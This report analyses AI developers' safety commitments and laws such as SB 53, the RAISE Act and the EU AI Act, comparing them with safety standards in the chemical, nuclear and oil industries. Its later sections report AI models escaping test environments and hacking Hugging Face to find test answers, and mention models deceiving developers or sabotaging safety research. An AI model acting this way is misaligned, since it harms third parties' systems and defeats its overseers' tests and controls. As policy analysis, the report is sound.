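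On average, the 16 companies satisfied 53% of the questions. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple did worst with 13%. The table lists some of the promises they kept most and least often.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
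| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share information about risks through such a forum | 7 |
| Test models for all the dangers on the White House's list | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Empower the teams responsible for trust and safety | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that helped sell their products, such as describing what their models can do, or that required little more than joining a group. All 16 got credit for joining a forum because they had joined a consortium run by a US government institute, but Wang and colleagues could find only seven that belonged to a forum where members clearly shared information about risks.

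Among the eight full commitments, companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%. Half of the companies raised that average by passing automatically, because they made no models that generate sound or images. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with eight companies scoring zero.

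A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reason not to disclose how they protect their weights, and some of the 16 largely do not develop models, so the commitment to protect weights fitted them poorly. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the low score on rewards, because a reward scheme has to be public to attract reports.

High scores are hard to interpret too, because Wang and colleagues did not measure what the companies were doing before they signed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes technical guidance on safety plans, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The guidance may have helped, but the members include the leading developers, which have more staff for this work and face more public scrutiny, and they would probably have outscored the others without it.

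### Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause

Most promises in the two studies were fairly easy to keep. It is hard for a developer to pause a new model while competitors carry on, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment to do so in February 2026.

Anthropic wrote in its original 2023 plan that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). It later described the plan as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The plan always had an exception, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic broadened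 the exception in the second version, in October 2024, so that it could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons in any case. Most of the stronger safeguards for future models are now recommendations, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to delay an extremely capable model if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all the competitors at that level have strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. It has no obligation to wait in a close race with a careless competitor, which is probably the most dangerous case.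 In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it describes as nonbinding.

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic adds that governments have acted slowly and that no company could meet the highest security standards without their help. Its tests were also less decisive than it had hoped. New models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments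 made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider any such commitment by an AI company worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who led the plan's rewrite at Anthropic, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been free to revise the plan and had warned that it might. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the plan was a binding promise. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

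Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the change fairly favourably, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that the company would not have kept. Their stronger criticism is that Anthropic could have made other promises that demanded little of it and did not depend on competitors. For example, it could have committed to minimum spending on its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. The argument about competitors explains why a company would not promise to pause alone, but not why Anthropic left out these smaller promises.

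Anthropic wrote in the new plan that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. This fits the expectation that guidance has little effect on a firm unwilling to accept the disadvantages of following it. But on 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes a different step, postponing training of the next flagship model until January. Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and as demonstrating principles he wants to see in law, while still calling a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable".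 Anthropic therefore slowed down nine months after it dropped its promise to pause, so the wording of a plan seems to be a poor guide to what the company will do, whether the plan includes a promise or omits one.

### How far each stage of adoption has gone

Published guidance has most clearly succeeded in getting developers to write down their safety practices, though most companies published theirs only after a public pledge. The ideas in the early proposals have also become law.

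Companies have been much slower to make their plans specific enough to check, and have sometimes removed detail on purpose. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed tests in its plan with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks and that its most accurate tests changed often. That is a reasonable scientific argument, but outsiders can check a fixed test more easily than a general requirement. Anthropic then revised the plan three more times between April and the end of May 2026, so anyone checking the company's conduct must first work out which version applied at the time.

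There is some evidence that developers follow their plans when doing so is not too burdensome. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models had reached a dangerous threshold. Anthropic was one of them, and it says its plan led it to build better filters for dangerous questions about weapons. In May 2025, the month it activated these safeguards, it also narrowed the accompanying security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the risks at that level did not call for it. The company may be right, but because the change came just as the standard took effect, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was a correction or a convenient adjustment.

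Other developers have clearly fallen short. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the customary report on a model and its test results, although it had committed to share such results. Grok 4 also exceeded thresholds for hacking ability that xAI had set in a draft of its safety plan. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, which it published in August.

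AI companies still do most of the checking on whether they follow their own safety plans. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic set that goal, designed the comparison used to assess the system and judged the result. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the effectiveness of safety plans is uncertain. They explain that few outsiders have assessed whether companies comply, because most plans are recent, little information is public and there are no standard external audits.

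It is even harder to establish whether the plans have reduced risk, and Anthropic's experience of testing for biological risk is discouraging. When quick tests stopped being informative, the company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were already available by the time such a study could finish.

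## When do standards and required plans change what firms do in other industries?

AI developers' safety plans are at most about three years old. Other industries have had safety standards and compulsory plans for decades, so researchers have been able to compare what firms signed with how much they polluted or how many of their workers got hurt. Some of these schemes changed firms' conduct a good deal and others hardly at all. The wording of the standard seems to matter less than whether a well-informed outsider checks the firm and can impose serious consequences if it fails.

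### How a standard puts pressure on a firm

A firm will meet a voluntary standard only if it gains something or avoids a loss by doing so, and the most obvious gains and losses come from buyers. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, argue that a certificate can show distant customers which suppliers are well run, provided that well-run firms can obtain it more cheaply than badly run ones. A university degree can work in the same way, as a signal of ability even if the student learned nothing. Some large buyers insist on a certificate. Ford required its suppliers to obtain one for environmental management, according to Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005).

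An insurer can charge a certified firm less, or refuse to cover an uncertified one. After an accident, a firm has to show in court that it took reasonable care. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a firm can cite its membership of an industry scheme as evidence that it followed accepted practice. A lawyer quoted in BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* (2022) calls a working safety management system a defence to any prosecution, though BSI sells certification and so has an interest in that view. Audits also carry a legal risk, because an auditor may document violations that a prosecutor could use. About 25 US states offered some protection to firms that promptly disclosed and corrected the violations their audits found.

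Regulators can reward good performers with fewer inspections, lighter penalties and faster permits, as in the American programmes described in *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management* (Issues in Science and Technology). They can also threaten stricter rules if a voluntary scheme fails. Firms in the same industry also have a reason to put pressure on each other, because the public tends to blame all of them for one company's accident. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations imposed environmental codes in industries that citizens and governments already distrusted. These codes may also protect the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that an accident at one American chemical firm did less harm to the others after the industry had created a body to regulate itself.

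All of these pressures can reward firms for holding a certificate rather than for the conduct it is meant to certify. If a firm's customers, insurer and inspectors check only the certificate, the firm has little reason to do more than obtain it.

### Do certificates make firms safer, or do safer firms get certificates?

Certified firms may have fewer accidents simply because careful firms are the ones that apply. Selection can also raise the accident rate among certified firms, if dangerous firms apply because they have the most people to reassure.

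Simple comparisons of certified and uncertified companies can be misleading. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,898 Spanish companies certified to OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, with 3,249 that were not. The certified companies had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and the others had 62, a gap that could be due to chance. But the rate of fatal accidents was more than twelve times as high at the certified companies, at 0.59 per 1,000 employees against 0.05. Certification was more common in dangerous lines of work, which probably explains much of the difference.

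One remedy is to pair each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compare how their injury rates change over time. If injuries fall by 30% at the certified workplaces and by 10% at their partners, the estimated effect of certification is the difference, 20 percentage points. This removes the effect of any advantage the certified workplaces had all along. It does not help if something else changed at the same time, for example if a new manager applied for the certificate and also replaced the dangerous machines.

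Another remedy is to look for something that pushes a firm to join a scheme but doesn't otherwise affect the plant being studied. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, did this for chemical companies that own several plants. An earlier draft of the paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join an industry scheme, which would then also cover its plant in Louisiana. New Jersey politics should not affect pollution in Louisiana directly, so if the Louisiana plant becomes cleaner, the scheme is the likely reason. The method would give the wrong answer if Dow developed cleaner technology in New Jersey and then installed it in Louisiana.

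### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the chemicals made in the US, responded in 1989 by creating a code called Responsible Care and making it a condition of membership.

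The code covered more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, it required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, and King and Lenox remark that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

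King and Lenox tested Responsible Care with the emissions reports that American plants must file by law. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. Firms that were larger, better known or more polluting than their peers were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the study, so a typical member could truthfully have reported great progress. But because non-members improved at least as fast, Responsible Care was probably not the cause.

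Correcting for selection makes the programme look worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase would cancel about four years of progress.

Members do seem to have had fewer accidents than similar plants over the same period. Estimates range from about 0.7 to 3 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the statistical method, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. It would make sense for the code to reduce accidents but not pollution, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and stops production, while much of the harm from pollution falls on neighbours. A code without penalties may help firms do what they already have good reason to do.

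From 2005 the association required members to obtain certification from an outside auditor. This is a better test of certification than most because the requirement applied to firms that had already joined for other reasons. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. These results make a large benefit unlikely, though they don't rule out a small one. The auditors, whom the companies paid, mainly checked that a firm had a proper management system, which a firm can have while still polluting heavily.

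*Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members of the programme nevertheless received fewer planned visits from government safety inspectors than other firms did, and that those visits may have been more lenient. This could also benefit the public if inspectors used the time saved well. The Mexican government's clean-industry certificate seems to have had little effect on the emissions of the firms that earned it, but total emissions apparently fell because regulators could concentrate on the firms without one.

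### Two standards with better results

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, launched in 1996. To get a certificate, a site has to review its environmental practices, decide who is responsible for what and plan how to correct problems, but it does not have to meet any limit on pollution. In the early years, certification cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per site, and the site then had an audit every year.

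Potoski and Prakash measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that American plants spent in breach of air pollution law. They adjusted for each plant's earlier record, how often inspectors visited and how likely it was to seek certification. Certification reduced the share of months in breach by 7.7 percentage points, or nearly two months out of 24. That is a big improvement, since the average plant was in breach for less than three months, but the margin of error runs from 1 to 14 points. They suggest that outside audits deter deliberate violations, while the management system catches those that stem from ignorance. Their companion study, *Covenants with weak swords*, concludes that certified plants also cut their emissions more than others.

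The best evidence on workplace safety comes from *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024), which combined records from large certification companies with official injury data. American workplaces that sought OHSAS 18001 certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so selection accounts for part of their good record. The study followed matched pairs of workplaces for several years before and after certification, and estimates that certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. The effect may depend on the type of work. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) found larger safety gains at manufacturers whose operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part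 quickly spreads to others.

| Scheme | Study | Sample | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, self-assessed | King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Members improved no faster than others, and perhaps more slowly |
| Responsible Care, mostly self-assessed | Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution |
| Responsible Care, outside certification | Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | No discernible effect on emissions |
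| Responsible Care, outside certification | Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | No significant effect on accidents |
| ISO 14001 | Potoski and Prakash | 3,709 plants, 151 of them certified | 7.7 points less time in breach of air pollution law |
| OHSAS 18001 | Viswanathan and colleagues | About 300 certified workplaces and their matches, within 1995–2016 | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |

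Certification to these standards appears to work, although certification under Responsible Care did not. One possible reason for the difference is that firms sought ISO 14001 and OHSAS 18001 individually, so many of them probably wanted to improve and would have improved somewhat without a certificate. Matching cannot fully correct for that. If so, a rule that forced every firm to obtain the same certificate would reduce injuries by less than 20%. Another possible reason is that injuries cost an employer money in lost work and insurance, so a system that helps prevent them recovers part of its own cost.

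### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of that year, American electricity companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to write standards for running nuclear plants and check that members met them. Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because one more serious accident at any plant could have shut down the whole industry. Chemical companies created Responsible Care out of a similar fear. INPO and Responsible Care differed greatly in how they treated members that lagged behind.

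INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know what good work looks like and where people might hide bad work. The team watches people work for about two weeks, then grades the plant from 1 to 5. Once a year, at a closed meeting, INPO's president shows the industry's chief executives how the plants compare. An executive whose plant has a bad grade must face others whose own businesses would suffer if that plant had an accident. The grades are not public, which probably makes it easier for plant staff to be frank with the visitors.

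A bad grade also costs a plant money, because it affects insurance premiums. Nuclear plants buy much of their insurance from a company they jointly own, which requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, also keeps its own inspectors at the plants and can order a reactor to close. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

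The regulator may have been the most important of these pressures. INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years, but an unfavourable grade and pressure from fellow executives were not enough to force a change while the plant could keep running. In March 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owners a scathing letter about the company's management, and its two most senior executives left soon afterwards.

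American reactors became much more reliable. A typical reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in 1980, and less than one a year by the late 1990s. Rees gives INPO much of the credit for making the industry safer, but the commission had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the operators had gained experience. Every company with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this often makes it hard to measure the effect of self-regulation in concentrated industries.

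Nuclear companies also had less to lose by cooperating than most firms do. King and Lenox point out that regulation limited competition between them. Most also sold electricity to customers who had no other supplier. A company could therefore send its best engineers to improve another company's plant without losing customers to it.

### Laws that require a plan but not its content

Some laws require firms to plan for a danger but let them decide what goes in the plan. California's SB 53 does this for frontier developers. Legislators tend to choose this approach when firms understand the danger better than officials do, or when firms differ too much for one rule to suit them all.

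The best-known test of the approach concerns toxic chemicals. By the late 1990s, 14 American states had laws on pollution-prevention planning. A typical law required a plant to work out how it used toxic chemicals, look for ways to use less and write a plan. In Massachusetts, a state-approved planner had to certify the plan, but the company did not have to carry it out. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear used data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare plants in these states with plants elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect. The laws applied to every plant above a certain size, so careful firms could not skew the comparison by volunteering, but states that passed such laws may have differed from the others in other ways.

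Plants that had to plan reduced their reported toxic releases by roughly 30% relative to the others, even though the laws did not require any reduction. The difference lasted for about six years after a state adopted its law, and then Bennear could no longer detect it. Perhaps the planners had already found the changes that saved money, such as stopping leaks or wasting less solvent, and only expensive ones remained. Or perhaps planning became routine and staff copied out the previous plan.

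Some of the reduction may not have been real. Plants have to report a chemical only if they use more than a certain amount, so a plant that falls below the threshold disappears from the data as though it had stopped polluting. Bennear later estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. Even after subtracting that 40%, planning achieved more than Responsible Care did.

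### The oil-spill plan at Deepwater Horizon

A required plan can also change almost nothing. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 people. Oil poured from the well for 87 days. BP had a spill response plan, as federal law required. It was nearly 600 pages long, and the Minerals Management Service, the agency in charge of offshore drilling, had approved it.

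*Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission on the spill, reports that BP copied material on wildlife from government websites without checking whether it applied to the Gulf. As a result, the plan covered protecting walruses, sea otters and sea lions, none of which live there. One of the expert advisers it listed was a biologist who had been dead for several years.

The plan's figures for recovering oil were a more serious problem. BP had prepared for a leak of up to 250,000 barrels a day, about four times the actual flow, and stated that its contractors could recover about 490,000 barrels a day. Skimming boats actually collected about 3% of the oil, an average of less than 2,000 barrels a day. Federal rules allowed companies to calculate their recovery capacity from the throughput of their equipment, but a skimmer can recover only the oil it reaches, and oil on the open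 sea spreads quickly into a thin film. The plan also included no quick way to stop a leak a mile under water, so engineers had to design and build the equipment while the oil was flowing.

Most of BP's largest rivals were no better prepared. ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had nearly identical oil spill response plans from the same contractor. Congressional investigators found that three of these plans for the Gulf of Mexico mentioned walruses, which don't live there. Each company had a plan that satisfied the agency, so none had a commercial reason to pay for a better one.

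BP complied only on paper, even though its plan was specific enough to check. Anyone could have found out whether walruses live in the Gulf. The agency could have asked BP to demonstrate that its boats could collect as much oil in open water as the plan claimed, but it approved the plan without that proof.

### When firms changed what they did

Firms sometimes improve without the threat of a large penalty. Plants in states that required plans and workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001 both improved, even though most risked no more than a small fine or the loss of a certificate. In both cases, firms stood to save money once someone made them look for the problem. Bennear's six-year result suggests that such savings eventually run out.

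Firms adopt a practice that costs more than it saves only if someone can penalize them for not adopting it. *Policing pollution*, a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council, suggests that most chemical firms may comply with a code voluntarily only if someone enforces it on the minority that would otherwise take advantage of them. Andrew King draws a similar conclusion from his research on several industries, writing in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes rely on impartial checks combined with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. Outside certification of Responsible Care added a check but little pressure, which may be why it had no measurable effect.

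A powerful customer can sometimes enforce safety rules in place of a regulator. In 2017 and 2018, 84 factories in Bangladesh that supplied an alliance of multinational clothing retailers took part in a randomised experiment. The alliance started with some of the factories, where it enforced a law requiring worker safety committees, and compliance there rose significantly compared with the rest. The retailers could stop buying from a factory that refused. A firm with thousands of small customers, or with one that cannot easily switch suppliers, would face much less pressure.

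Whoever applies the pressure must also check what the firm does in practice. INPO's visitors watched operators at work, whereas BP's regulator approved a document. The simplest way to make a required plan more like an INPO visit is an unannounced drill, in which the firm must carry out the plan while someone who knows the work watches.

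## What standards and legal duties now apply to AI developers, and what have they changed?

Governments have begun to turn AI developers' voluntary safety plans into legal duties. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, the European Union gained the power to fine developers that August, and New York's law starts on 1 January 2027. All three let developers decide much of what their plans contain. No regulator appears to have announced a fine under any of them. The clearest changes in how developers worked in 2026 came after their own models broke into other organisations' computers.

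### Which rules are binding

| Rule | Main duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | In force from 1 January 2027 |
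| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks; following the code of practice is one way to comply | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| European technical standards | None, but a company that meets one gets the benefit of the doubt on the matching legal duty | None | None | As each standard comes out |
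| ISO/IEC 42001 | None by law; a certified company must run a management system for AI | Certification company | Loss of the certificate | Published December 2023 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Four layers of controls and audits | None | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

Both American laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue of about $500 million or more. Smaller developers of such models must still publish basic facts about them and report critical incidents, but SB 53's penalty clause applies only to the large developers.

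SB 53 was stricter in draft. An analysis for the California Assembly describes a version that would have required annual outside audits from 2030, once there were enough auditors, but legislators later dropped this requirement. Other changes included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and making developers' assessments of the risk from internal use confidential, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature. New York also removed compulsory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act before the governor signed it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Illinois kept the requirement in its own law, SB 315.

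New York's law is similar to California's, but its regulator will be stronger. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will monitor compliance and can write further rules. Large developers must register with the office and share its running costs. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports but has no comparable power to make rules. A federal challenge could still overturn both laws, because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

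CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models, more kinds of risk and a wider set of harms than any American state law. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the most powerful models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety plan, send the European Commission a report on each model and have independent evaluators test each model. The testing requirement has exceptions, including when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the AI Act still applies to it.

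The EU's penalties are also much larger. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could owe the EU up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

European standards bodies are writing technical standards to support the AI Act, but most of these concern particular uses of AI, such as recruitment software and medical devices, rather than catastrophic risks from frontier models. The standards are also late, as the Commission asked for them in 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the legal duties they support, partly because the standards were not ready. Developers of general-purpose models can rely on the code of practice until a European standard covers them.

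ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, a company must assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The standard sets no limits on models' capabilities. ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, likewise sets no limits on pollution, yet it seems to have reduced breaches of pollution law. There is no comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025 and disclosed in 2026 that its models had entered outside systems without permission four times. These incidents don't show that the certificate was worthless, but an auditor can approve a company's management system without testing whether its models can escape from a test environment.

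### How SB 53 makes a company's own plan enforceable

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which first requires a large developer to publish a plan describing its approach to ten subjects. These include how it decides that a model is dangerous, what protections it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law sets no minimum for the use of outside evaluators, so a company could satisfy that requirement by explaining that it seldom uses them.

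Once it has published the plan, the company must follow it. Failing to do so is a violation even if nobody gets hurt. By the time it releases each new model, the company must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and what else it did to follow the plan. Outsiders can then compare the report with the plan.

The company may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it has followed the plan, unless it does so in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Employees who work on serious risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for doing so. Only the attorney general, not a customer, competitor or campaign group, can sue the company under the law's penalty clause.

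A company can change its plan at any time. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could apply a weaker plan for several weeks before outsiders saw it.

A dispute over an OpenAI model shows how much depends on the plan's wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of hacking risk in its own safety plan. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused the company of breaking the law. The group argued that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its plan required at that level against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research.

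OpenAI replied that its plan required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It had no definitive test of this ability, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. It conceded that the plan's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its meaning in the report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the plan did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

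OpenAI's own plan set out both the disputed safeguards and the condition that would have triggered them. If the plan had named a specific test and the score that would trigger the safeguards, the attorney general could have checked the company's claim fairly easily. Because it didn't, the state would have had to persuade a court that OpenAI had misread the plan.

### The incentive to promise less

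Suppose one developer promises to test every new model for hacking ability before its staff use it, while a rival promises to do so "as appropriate". If both let staff start using a model on Monday and begin the tests on Thursday, the first developer has violated SB 53 and the rival probably hasn't. Lawyers at the first company then have a good reason to recommend the rival's wording, even if the engineers intend to keep testing early.

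Several parts of the law work against this incentive. A company cannot drop any of the ten subjects from its plan, it has to justify material changes in public, and its critics can compare the old and new versions. The fine is also small, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large. A court case or an official finding that the company broke its word would probably worry executives more, especially when they are seeking investors.

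It is hard to tell whether the law has weakened any plans. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, has warned that many developers are quietly retreating from safety commitments, KQED reports. But Google DeepMind and xAI had already weakened their plans in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. A month after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, but it gave competition as its main reason. Competition and legal risk both push companies towards vaguer promises, and nobody seems to have separated their effects.

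New York's new office could use its rule-making power to require certain details in every plan. Companies would then have less incentive to be vague, because their rivals would have to be equally specific.

### A break-in that the law did not cover

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face found that the attack involved more than 17,000 actions, according to a letter to OpenAI from several state attorneys general (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

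California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That is unsurprising given the law's definitions. Developers must report a loss of control or a theft of model weights only if it causes death or injury. A cyberattack by a model counts as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

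New York uses the same definitions, so its shorter deadline would not have helped. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), an early draft of a federal law, defines a critical safety incident more broadly, as any loss of control of a frontier model or any failure of its protections, whether or not anyone is hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face would almost certainly have counted under that definition.

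OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident covered conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face attack but not, for example, a model secretly sabotaging its own developer's research. OpenAI had an interest in a rule that also bound its competitors, but that doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

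California's legislative session ended ten days after OpenAI published its request. On 4 September Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, joined lawmakers from New York and Illinois in asking developers to establish a voluntary industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

### The White House Accord and other federal plans

On 29 September, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA.

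They committed their companies to four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, including whether they enter other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
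- An independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they identify.

On paper, this is more demanding than SB 53, which requires a developer to describe its approach to outside evaluators but does not require it to use any. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassment and perhaps stricter laws later, since the text leaves open the possibility of making the commitments law.

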